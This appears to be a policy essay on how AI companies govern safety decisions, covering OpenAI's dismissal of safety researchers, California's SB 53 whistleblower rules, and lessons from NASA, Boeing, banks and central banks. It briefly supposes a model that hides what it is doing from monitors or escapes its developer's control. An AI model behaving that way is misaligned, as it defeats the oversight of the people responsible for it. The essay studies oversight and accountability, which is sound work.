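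OpenAI answered the next day in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express printed in full. They said that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI has not published a description of that further breach. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later said that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers about monitoring and outside auditors.

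Several facts favour OpenAI's account. It was investigating a leak about one of its most valuable secrets, and self-deleting messages on an unapproved app destroy the record that might have cleared their senders. An employer can also have good legal reasons not to publish an investigation's findings. The company had tolerated open criticism from these people. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, as thezvi records.

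The researchers' suspicion is reasonable too. OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of outside scrutiny on the same afternoon, gave them reasons that aren't obviously consistent, and apparently put nothing in writing. Korbak believes the cause was his warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). But nobody outside the company, including Korbak, can see the investigation's findings. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have forgiven in less troublesome employees.

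Remaining staff have to decide what to do without knowing which account is right. OpenAI's denial can't reassure them much because, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have a strong reason to deny it. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but even a fully justified dismissal could frighten colleagues who can't see the justification. OpenAI could reduce the fear by letting an independent reviewer examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion. The SSC is the obvious body to commission that review, but the published reply to the letter came from management.

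OpenAI has not so far used the dismissals to retreat from outside scrutiny, which was the worst fear in the letter. Later in October, the company said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside it to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November.

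The case resembles one from 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that the real reason for his dismissal was that he had taken security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied this. The company had two years after that case to write clearer rules about what staff may show to outside researchers, though the resemblance doesn't prove retaliation in either case.

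### What the law protects

OpenAI's old exit agreements put departing staff's shares at risk if they criticised the company, and forbade them to reveal that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox published them in May 2024.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it mainly covers illegal conduct and many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal. They wanted companies to give up non-disparagement terms that bar criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. If those channels failed, they wanted protection for employees who went public. The Verge's *Former OpenAI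 employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* also reports their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out.

California met some of these demands in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and hurting someone. To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

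An employee who reports a reasonable concern is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models able to act autonomously over long periods, and that the SAG had confirmed this model could not. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability, according to Fortune (2026). An employee who reasonably disagreed with the SAG could have taken the question to the attorney general, and OpenAI could not lawfully have punished her for it, even if the SAG was correct.

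Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. The required updates make this stronger than a hotline alone. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

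Suppose a safety researcher has logs in which a model hides what it is doing, and she reasonably believes that they reveal a catastrophic danger. Whether SB 53 protects her depends on whom she shows them to:

| Who sees the logs? | Does SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|
| Her manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
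| An outside safety group, such as METR or Redwood Research | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

The act therefore does not cover disclosures to the audience that the three OpenAI researchers were accused of talking to. They would have a better legal argument based on what they had told their own executives. Balesni's warnings to a senior executive might count as protected reports if a court accepted that hard-to-monitor designs were a specific danger and not just a general worry about the future. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him for mishandling information even if he had never objected.

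There is a case for leaving outside groups off the list, since a nonprofit can leak or be hacked, and a company that loses the design of its best model can't get it back. But government lawyers may need weeks to find someone who can interpret the logs, while METR's researchers could do it in an afternoon. A company can itself allow staff to talk to outside groups by naming the groups and listing what staff must hold back. Anthropic did so in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access". It told employees to share information with them, apart from categories such as model architectures, so an Anthropic researcher can now tell in advance which conversations are allowed.

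Other laws leave much the same gap. California's general whistleblower statute covers ordinary engineers as well as safety staff, but mainly when they report lawbreaking to the government or to people inside the company. A 2016 federal law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to a safety researcher. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend federal protection to contractors as well as employees and offer reinstatement and double back pay. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it too would protect reports to the government and inside the company, but not to nonprofits.

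### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", counted 1,386 signers and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI companies. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI.

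A substantial number of people signed a request that could make their own shares less valuable. The signatures don't show what the other 90% thought. Some may have disagreed, and others may have worried about their jobs or thought petitions were useless. Staff who signed might still oppose a pause by their employer alone, since they asked for everyone to slow down together.

In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter calling for Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Once most colleagues had signed and Altman looked likely to return, refusing took some courage, so the 95% may overstate support for him, while the 8–10% may understate support for slowing down. If staff circulated the pacing letter again after the October dismissals and fewer people signed, nobody could tell whether opinions had changed or people were frightened. A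 board would learn much more from an anonymous survey of all staff, run by an outside body that published the questions and the response rate.

Staff statements can still matter outside the company. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quoted current and former employees who had warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". No court has tested the state's allegations, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

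### Directors, chambers and stop buttons

Staff could share in decisions, not only comment on them. In Germany, employees of companies with more than 2,000 workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders' side can usually still win a vote, because it effectively chooses the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. An AI company could adopt a modest version without a new law. Anthropic, for instance, already has a class of shares through which employees vote on certain matters, and it could let that class elect a director.

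A director elected by staff would see the board's papers and could ask why management had refused a delay. But she would have to keep most of what she learned confidential, so colleagues could not easily check whether she had represented them well. She would also have only one vote, and the staff who elected her might mostly work on products rather than safety.

The Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras would give employees much more power. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), she argues that workers invest their labour in a company as shareholders invest their capital, so both should govern it. She proposes two chambers, one representing investors and the other employees. A majority in each would have to approve the company's top management and main decisions. She bases this on the way parliaments acquired a second chamber when people without property won a share of power.

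At an AI company, the employees' chamber could refuse to approve a weaker frontier safety policy, or a chief executive who kept overruling the safety lead. This power would restrain management more than any hotline. But the process would be slow, and elected representatives would have trouble judging a disputed test result two days before a launch, so the chambers would be better suited to questions about the rules than to questions about a particular model. They would represent only employees and investors, although a dangerous release could hurt people outside both groups.

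For urgent dangers, a company could let any employee working on a model trigger a short pause, with a senior safety official's approval required to extend it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends something similar for a government-run AI project, where technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. She also proposes a dissent process that must resolve concerns rather than just record them, with a representative to argue the employee's case so that the employee can remain anonymous.

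The training time lost to false alarms depends heavily on how long each pause lasts. Suppose 400 people work on a training run and each raises a false alarm once every four years, causing 100 pauses a year. The company would lose more than a quarter of its training time if each pause lasted 24 hours, but only about eight days a year if each lasted two hours. Two hours is enough for a colleague to check whether a model has reached the internet, though not to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI could extend its thirty-minute rule for automated alerts to written alarms from employees.

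The employee would have to write down what she saw, because colleagues whose work had stopped would be entitled to reasons from her, just as they would be from a safety lead. The company would have to promise not to punish anyone for raising an alarm in good faith, or nobody would raise one. It could withdraw the right from someone who kept using it without grounds. The official who decides on an extension should not be the person in charge of the training run. Work would resume after two hours if that official did nothing, so the company would also need to always have someone on duty.

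### Staff who own shares

A serious objection to all these proposals is that employees of AI companies often own a lot of stock. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 on paper if a delay cut the share price by 5%. Staff may therefore want a quick release as much as investors do, and the revolt of November 2023 suggests that they can act on that preference.

The objection is strong against giving staff the power to push a release through, but much weaker against letting them delay one, because an employee who asks for a delay is usually acting against her own financial interest. That makes her warning more believable, though she could still be mistaken or trying to slow down a rival team. A staff director or an employees' chamber could vote for or against a release, and could also vote to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed for good reason. An employee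 with a stop button can only delay a release, and a senior official can end the delay two hours later.

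## What do independent safety and risk bodies elsewhere show?

Few people at AI companies have used internal safety authority against strong opposition, so the companies' history provides limited evidence of how well it works. Spaceflight, aviation, banking and monetary policy have a longer record. In each field, somebody has had the job of refusing colleagues or politicians who wanted to go ahead, and investigators or economists have studied the results.

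### NASA: safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers cancelled the request because they believed foam could not do serious damage.

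The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called on NASA to change its culture as well as the shuttle's fuel tank. An inquiry after the 1986 Challenger accident had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, which budget cuts had left short of staff, independence and authority. The board expected NASA to have fixed this, but found that it largely had not. The safety staff got most of their money from the shuttle programme, so they depended on the managers whose decisions they were supposed to question. The programme could also waive its own technical requirements. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick, a journalist at FlightGlobal, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

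The board recommended an independent technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to the text that Spaceflight Now published, the authority would set technical standards, be the only body that could grant exceptions to them, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. An AI company's managers could similarly get used to a worrying test result if they saw it in every new model.

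NASA agreed, in the *Organizational Structure* chapter of its follow-up review, that its safety and engineering bodies lacked authority and independence. It first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who shared it among named specialists. It soon replaced this arrangement with separate chains of command for engineering, safety and health, which run to headquarters outside the programmes. If a programme manager and one of these specialists disagree, the dispute can go up to NASA's administrator.

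The new system was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Both officials kept their objections on record but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew could shelter there. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. The public knew who had objected, who had decided and why, whereas OpenAI has not said who decided on its pauses in 2026.

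Reorganising NASA did not stop the foam from breaking off. An independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of only 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again, and the next flight lost another large piece of foam, according to BTW Media.

The comparison with AI companies is strongest on funding. An AI company could pay its safety staff from a budget that the head of research does not control. At OpenAI, the Foundation could hire its own researchers for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), much as NASA headquarters was to fund the technical authority. The comparison is weaker for the power to grant exceptions, because NASA had detailed engineering standards and AI companies are still working out theirs. Unlike AI companies, NASA also had no competitor about to launch a better product.

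### Boeing: employees who certified their employer's aircraft

American manufacturers cannot sell a new aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid these "authorised representatives", but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they decided whether a design met the rules.

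The FAA meant to delegate the certification of well-understood designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. But its delegates often did more than 90% of the certification work, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff wrote it after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

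The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which authorised representatives had raised safety problems inside Boeing but had not told the FAA, because no rule required them to. It also obtained an internal survey from November 2016, when Boeing was seeking certification for the MAX, in which more than 520 members of the certification unit took part. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those said it had happened more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their two roles.

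Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, instead told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Both numbers can be true, and together they suggest that a reporting channel doesn't remove the pressure. However, the survey recorded what people had perceived, covered more than the MAX, and did not establish how many decisions the pressure changed.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who does certification work on its behalf, and to assign these employees advisers from its own staff. The employees gained the right to speak to the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with their work risks a civil penalty. The act also restricted what the FAA could delegate on critical design features, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical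 information, and extended whistleblower protection to their employees.

The changes seem to have helped without solving the problem. After the act passed, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure at Boeing. The committee also described a GE engineer who tested engines for the FAA while GE expected him to prepare the same engines to pass. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing had reorganised the certification unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

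Safety staff at AI companies are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, who had the backing of a federal regulator and detailed rules to apply. If those representatives felt pressure, a researcher whose only superior is the head of research probably will too. The 2020 act offers a fairly easy remedy that a company could adopt by itself. The board's safety committee could approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the people who judge whether a model is safe, and those people could speak to the committee without going through management.

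The House committee found that the FAA's senior managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts to support Boeing's business interests, so independence from the company would not have been enough. An AI company's safety committee could make the same mistake if it came to see a successful launch as its own goal.

### Banks: does the risk officer's standing matter?

Accident reports are written after a failure, so they can make an ordinary arrangement look obviously defective. Banks allow a better comparison, because many faced the same crisis with risk officers of different standing.

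Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. Together they held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers measured the strength of a company's risk management from six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
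- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six into an index, using a statistical method that sets the weights from the data rather than from their own judgment. They then compared the index with "tail risk", a company's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

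Companies that scored higher on the index had lower tail risk the following year. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with a 5.4% fall in tail risk between companies and a 13.2% fall within the same company over time. These falls are relative to average tail risk, so a typical loss on a bad day would shrink from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%. Companies with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

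Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers might be a sign of caution rather than a cause of it. Ellul and Yerramilli's comparisons within the same company rule out an unchanging culture as the explanation. They also predicted each company's index from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and found the same pattern. But a bank might become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year, and the researchers acknowledge that this is very hard to separate from a real effect of the officer.

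Every company in the researchers' sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so having one did not distinguish the safer companies. When the researchers separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, the board's oversight seemed to explain most of the lower tail risk during the crisis. This evidence is tentative, because neither measure alone reproduced the main result when they looked at changes within companies. It suggests that an AI company that appoints a safety executive should also find directors who understand safety and meet often.

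The study also gives reason to doubt that companies learn from a crisis, since the banks that suffered most in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards. OpenAI responded better after the Hugging Face attack by adding new controls, but it is too early to know whether they will last.

The percentages don't carry over to AI. Tail risk measures what shareholders lose in a bad couple of weeks, so a risk officer who prevents those losses serves the bank's owners. A safety lead at an AI company may have to cost shareholders money to protect people outside the company. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of data banks have on bad loans.

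### Central banks: why give away a power you want to keep?

Governments sometimes delegate power to a body because they don't trust themselves to use it well. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2%, and workers agree to pay rises on that basis. Shortly before an election, the government could cut interest rates and let inflation reach 5%. Wages would then buy less than workers had expected, so firms could afford to hire more people. But workers would learn to expect this and ask for 5% rises, leaving the country with 5% inflation and no extra jobs.

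The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977). The government's promise may be sincere, but everyone knows it will have a reason to break it later. It can make the promise more believable by handing control of interest rates to officials who don't face election. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. As with the findings on banks' risk officers, though, the link may not be causal, because countries that particularly dislike inflation may be more likely to create independent central banks.

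An AI company has a similar problem. Its chief executive may sincerely promise in January to hold back any unsafe model, but if a competitor launches one in June, the company has a commercial reason to break that promise. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how hard such promises are to keep when the people who made them can also change them.

Delegation to officials whom nobody elected needs a justification, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to supply one in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argued that a democracy should insulate a body from daily politics only under certain conditions. Applied to a committee that can stop a model, the main ones give mixed results:

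1. **The goal is clear enough to monitor.** A central bank can aim for 2% inflation, and anyone can check whether it succeeded. "Acceptable risk" is much vaguer. A company could do better by naming outcomes, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, but people would still disagree about what counts as serious.
2. **People's preferences are fairly stable.** Nearly everyone wants to avoid an AI-assisted pandemic. There is much less agreement about how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research.
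3. **There is a problem of commitment.** A safety committee meets this condition easily, because the temptation to release a model is strongest just when a competitor has released one.
4. **The tools will probably work.** Blocking a release certainly keeps that model from customers. It may not prevent the harm if a competitor sells something similar, and nobody knows how well many of the alternative safeguards work.
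5. **The body does not make major choices about values or about who gains and loses.** This is a difficult condition for a safety committee. When OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a few testers, it also decided who could use them for defence. Interest rates help some people and hurt others too, so the condition can't require perfect neutrality, but it does favour a narrow mandate limited to severe harm.

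Tucker adds rules for designing the body. The law should state the body's purpose, powers and limits. The body should have known procedures, and he prefers a committee whose members each have one vote to a single powerful official. The body should publish the principles it will follow and disclose enough for elected politicians to judge both its work and whether the arrangement still makes sense. Everyone should know in advance who decides what happens in an emergency that the body's powers do not cover.

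The SSC does reasonably well on powers, because the agreement with California states that it can halt a release. It does badly on openness, because the public learned from a lawsuit that it had asked for two delays, whereas the Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is further from Tucker's model than the SSC is, because the officer is a single official who shares decisions with the chief executive.

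A government can keep the power to overrule a central bank without making the bank's independence worthless. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can give the Bank orders on monetary policy only in extreme economic circumstances, and an order lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days. The Treasury did not use this power in the power's first 25 years. An AI company could let its chief executive overrule a safety committee on similar terms, with written reasons and the approval of a separate body. For a model release, that approval would have to come first, because someone could misuse the model within 28 days.

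### What replaces the legislature?

Tucker's account depends on a legislature that sets the goal, supervises the body and can change the law. A company's board can play a similar role for a safety committee by writing its mandate, questioning its members regularly, and amending the mandate if it works badly. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board could do this for the SSC, and at Anthropic, the board could do it together with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

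But voters choose a legislature and can remove it over how it delegates power. A hospital patient whom a released model might harm has no such vote at OpenAI or Anthropic. The board also runs a business that earns money from releases, so it faces the same temptation that delegation was supposed to remove.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware partly fill this gap at OpenAI, since voters elect them and OpenAI needs California's consent to abolish the SSC. They can enforce the arrangement but did not decide how much risk the committee should accept, so their role is more like that of a court guarding a constitution than that of a legislature.

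### Three lines inside a company

Even a well-designed committee needs people below it to do the daily work. Many banks and other large companies divide this work under the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors updated in 2020. Operating staff manage the risks of their own work. A risk function sets standards, gives expert advice and challenges what operating staff do. Internal auditors check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than to management.

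Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be the operating staff, and the risk function could include safety, security and compliance specialists. Schuett argued that the model could expose risks that no team was managing, improve how companies handle other risks, and help the board oversee management. He offered this as a plausible argument by analogy, since there was little direct evidence that the model works.

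Suppose a new model might help hackers break into hospitals. The product team tests for this and builds filters. The risk function checks whether the tests were hard enough, tries to get round the filters, and objects if it succeeds. Six months later, an auditor reads the records of twenty launches and finds that the risk function raised concerns about nine of them but management changed nothing. The board would probably never have learned this from reports on individual launches.

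OpenAI blurs the first two roles by putting its safety department under the head of research, and Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures covers only part of an auditor's job.

The model does not by itself give anyone a veto, and it can provide false comfort. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had given banks false comfort before the financial crisis. The commission found that responsibility had become blurred and that risk officers had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's results, and suggests that the number of lines a company has matters less than whether anyone in its risk function can win an argument.

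### Do safety teams make everyone else less careful?

If one department is responsible for safety, other staff may conclude that they are not. Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist in Australia, warns that as safety bureaucracies grow, workers can stop treating safety as their own moral duty and treat it as paperwork they owe to officials who don't do the work themselves. An engineer may then make sure a form is complete but no longer consider whether the product is dangerous.

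Dean Ball quotes this warning in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, written after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024. Ball is a policy analyst who later became the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He argues that a separate safety team easily becomes an internal police force. Product engineers resent it and discount even its legitimate warnings, while the team becomes preoccupied with compliance and misses new dangers. He points out that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team because making models more capable is everyone's job, and he thinks safety should be too. He therefore considered it healthy to move safety researchers into other teams, although he accepts that some central oversight is essential.

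Ball is right about the danger of box-ticking. The Columbia board itself complained that system safety engineering at NASA was separated from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. A safety team that first sees a model a week before launch will also have too little influence on its design.

Ball's use of Columbia as evidence against separate safety teams is less convincing. He says managers ignored the safety staff partly because they saw safety as a formality. The accident board recommended giving safety and technical staff more independence, with their own funding and the power to refuse exceptions, rather than dissolving them into the shuttle programme. Boeing is an even harder case for Ball, because its authorised representatives worked among the engineers whose designs they judged, and many felt pressure from colleagues and managers.

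A reader of Ball's essay also fairly objected that Superalignment was a research project, not an internal watchdog. Moving researchers closer to product teams may help them do useful work, and it is different from asking a product manager to decide whether to delay her own launch.

The three lines model offers a way to keep both kinds of responsibility. The product team would have to write and sign a case that its model is safe before the safety team saw it. The safety team could reject the case but would not write it. Engineers could no longer assume that safety was somebody else's job, and the people who wanted the launch would not make the final decision about whether it was safe.

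## Can a company's own safety body rightly decide risks for the public?

Suppose an AI company runs its safety process perfectly. Its safety committee understands the models, sees every test result, publishes its rules and reasons, and hears appeals from staff. The committee concludes that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a serious attack on a hospital within a year, decides that the benefits are worth the risk, and approves the release. A hospital patient who has never used the company's products could fairly ask who gave the committee the right to accept that risk for her.

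The board gave the committee its power, but a board can delegate only what it has, which is the right to run the company. Engineers accepted the committee's power in their contracts, and investors knew about it when they bought their shares. None of them can consent to a risk on the patient's behalf.

### Good procedure without a mandate

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that good procedure can make private power less arbitrary without authorising it. One of his examples is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. The board may improve how Meta moderates speech, but it cannot explain why Meta should have so much power over public speech. Similarly, a safety committee can show that it weighed the risk to the hospital carefully, but not why the company was entitled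 to make the decision.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean public belief that a power is rightful, which is only perceived legitimacy. He reports a study in which Chinese respondents saw policies that followed legal forms as more legitimate, even without independent courts and even when the policy was online censorship. An AI company could similarly win public trust with published rules and professional-looking reviews. Abiri warns that such measures may change little in practice. Even if they worked well, the patient's question would remain.

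Abiri addresses that question more directly in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), about the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. He complains of a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to set the principles that govern AI. He argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects, even if somebody has to decide and Anthropic does so thoughtfully.

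Public involvement is possible. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a model. The public's list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning.

A safety committee could not easily do the same two days before a launch, and few members of the public could interpret a test of an AI model's hacking skills. But a representative group could say in advance how much risk to hospitals it would accept, and for what benefits. Its answer would still not bind people in other countries, and Abiri himself doubts that a single global set of rules would win recognition everywhere.

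### Testing a set of failing grades

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost (2026) graded six arrangements for governing AI or, in one case, nuclear material. He rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, four of which matter most here. Legitimacy is whether an arrangement gives public reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. For accountability, he used Bovens's test of information, debate and consequences. Corrigibility is whether anyone outside can correct or halt the AI system, and non-domination is whether affected people can effectively contest decisions.

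| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The companies' failing grade for legitimacy follows largely from how Rost defines failure. He asks about reasons, but under his criteria private actors fail if they exercise government-like power without democratic authorisation. A company could publish excellent reasons and still fail. That may be the right result, but it restates Abiri's objection without adding evidence for it.

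Rost's grade for accountability is too harsh for OpenAI. Rost writes that no outside body can demand a justification from the companies or impose consequences on them. But OpenAI's agreement with California lets the state's attorney general question the Foundation and take it to court. Rost's scale uses "strained" for accountability that exists but works badly, and that grade would fit OpenAI better.

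His verdict on non-domination is the most convincing. A patient who distrusts an AI medical device can ask for a second opinion, and her doctor can ignore its recommendations. But neither can opt out of the risk that a stranger will use a model to attack their hospital, or appeal to the committee that approved the model.

Rost did all the grading alone. He treated all the companies' commitments as one case, so readers cannot use his grades to tell a strong safety committee from a weak one. He acknowledges that the companies may score badly because their commitments are voluntary rather than because their models are so capable. If so, better institutions could raise the grades.

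The companies do better than the UK institute on corrigibility because they can stop their own models, which the institute cannot do. Taking that power away from the companies before anyone else had it would leave the public worse off, no matter how weak the companies' mandate is.

### What a company owes to strangers

Even if a safety committee used its power well and for good ends, Lazar would still ask whether the people it governs had authorised it democratically.

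Whether a safety committee governs the public is debatable. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. A committee that decides which requests a model refuses governs the model's users in roughly this sense. It gives no orders to people who don't use the model, such as the hospital patient, though its decisions may endanger them, as a chemical plant can endanger its neighbours without governing them. The company could therefore argue that Lazar's strictest standard protects only its users, who have accepted its terms of service.

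This argument doesn't help the company much. Lazar doubts that accepting terms of service authorises much, because people often have no reasonable alternative and cannot consent to burdens that fall on others. The patient is one of those others and has not agreed to anything, so the company has even less claim to her consent than to its users'.

Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and can sometimes give them privately to its representatives. An army shouldn't tell its enemies how it uses AI against them, but it should tell elected overseers in a secure setting. Similarly, an AI company would be reckless to publish the flaws its model found in hospital software, but it could show them to a few legislators advised by suitable experts.

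Some people would care only whether the committee makes good decisions, just as patients accept a drug that works even if nobody knows why. Lazar replies that medicine has controlled trials, and that doctors usually want what their patients want. Nobody can run a controlled trial of AI catastrophes, and the company makes money when its committee approves its plans.

### A standard that does not require elections

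Democratic authorisation may be too much to ask of every institution that affects strangers. Nobody elects the World Trade Organization, yet its rules affect people in most countries. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for such bodies. An institution must meet a moral minimum, which rules out persistent violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people would not otherwise get. It must have integrity, meaning that its actions broadly match what it claims to do. It must also give outsiders enough information to hold it to account and to contest the terms of that accountability.

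The standard was written for institutions that states create, so applying it to a company's safety committee is a stretch. As long as no public body can do the job, a committee that sometimes stops dangerous models would probably meet the first two conditions. But the committee's benefit depends on the alternatives. If a competent regulator could take over without unreasonable difficulty or expense, a company that resisted the change could no longer defend its committee on the grounds that nobody else could do the job.

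Integrity is a harder condition. If Kokotajlo's account of Bing's launch is right, Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board failed it, because the board did not act even after it learned of the test in India. OpenAI's present Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may do much better, but outsiders have not seen its full mandate, so they cannot compare its conduct with that mandate.

Buchanan and Keohane also wanted global institutions to have the continuing consent of democratic states. An AI company can usually claim only that democratic states have not stopped it.

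### How broad should the authority be?

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders proposes that anyone making a decision that could lead to disaster should seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. Saunders worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years and began thinking about his principles when the company was debating its first Preparedness Framework. A senior executive had asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release a model with a "Critical" level of risk.

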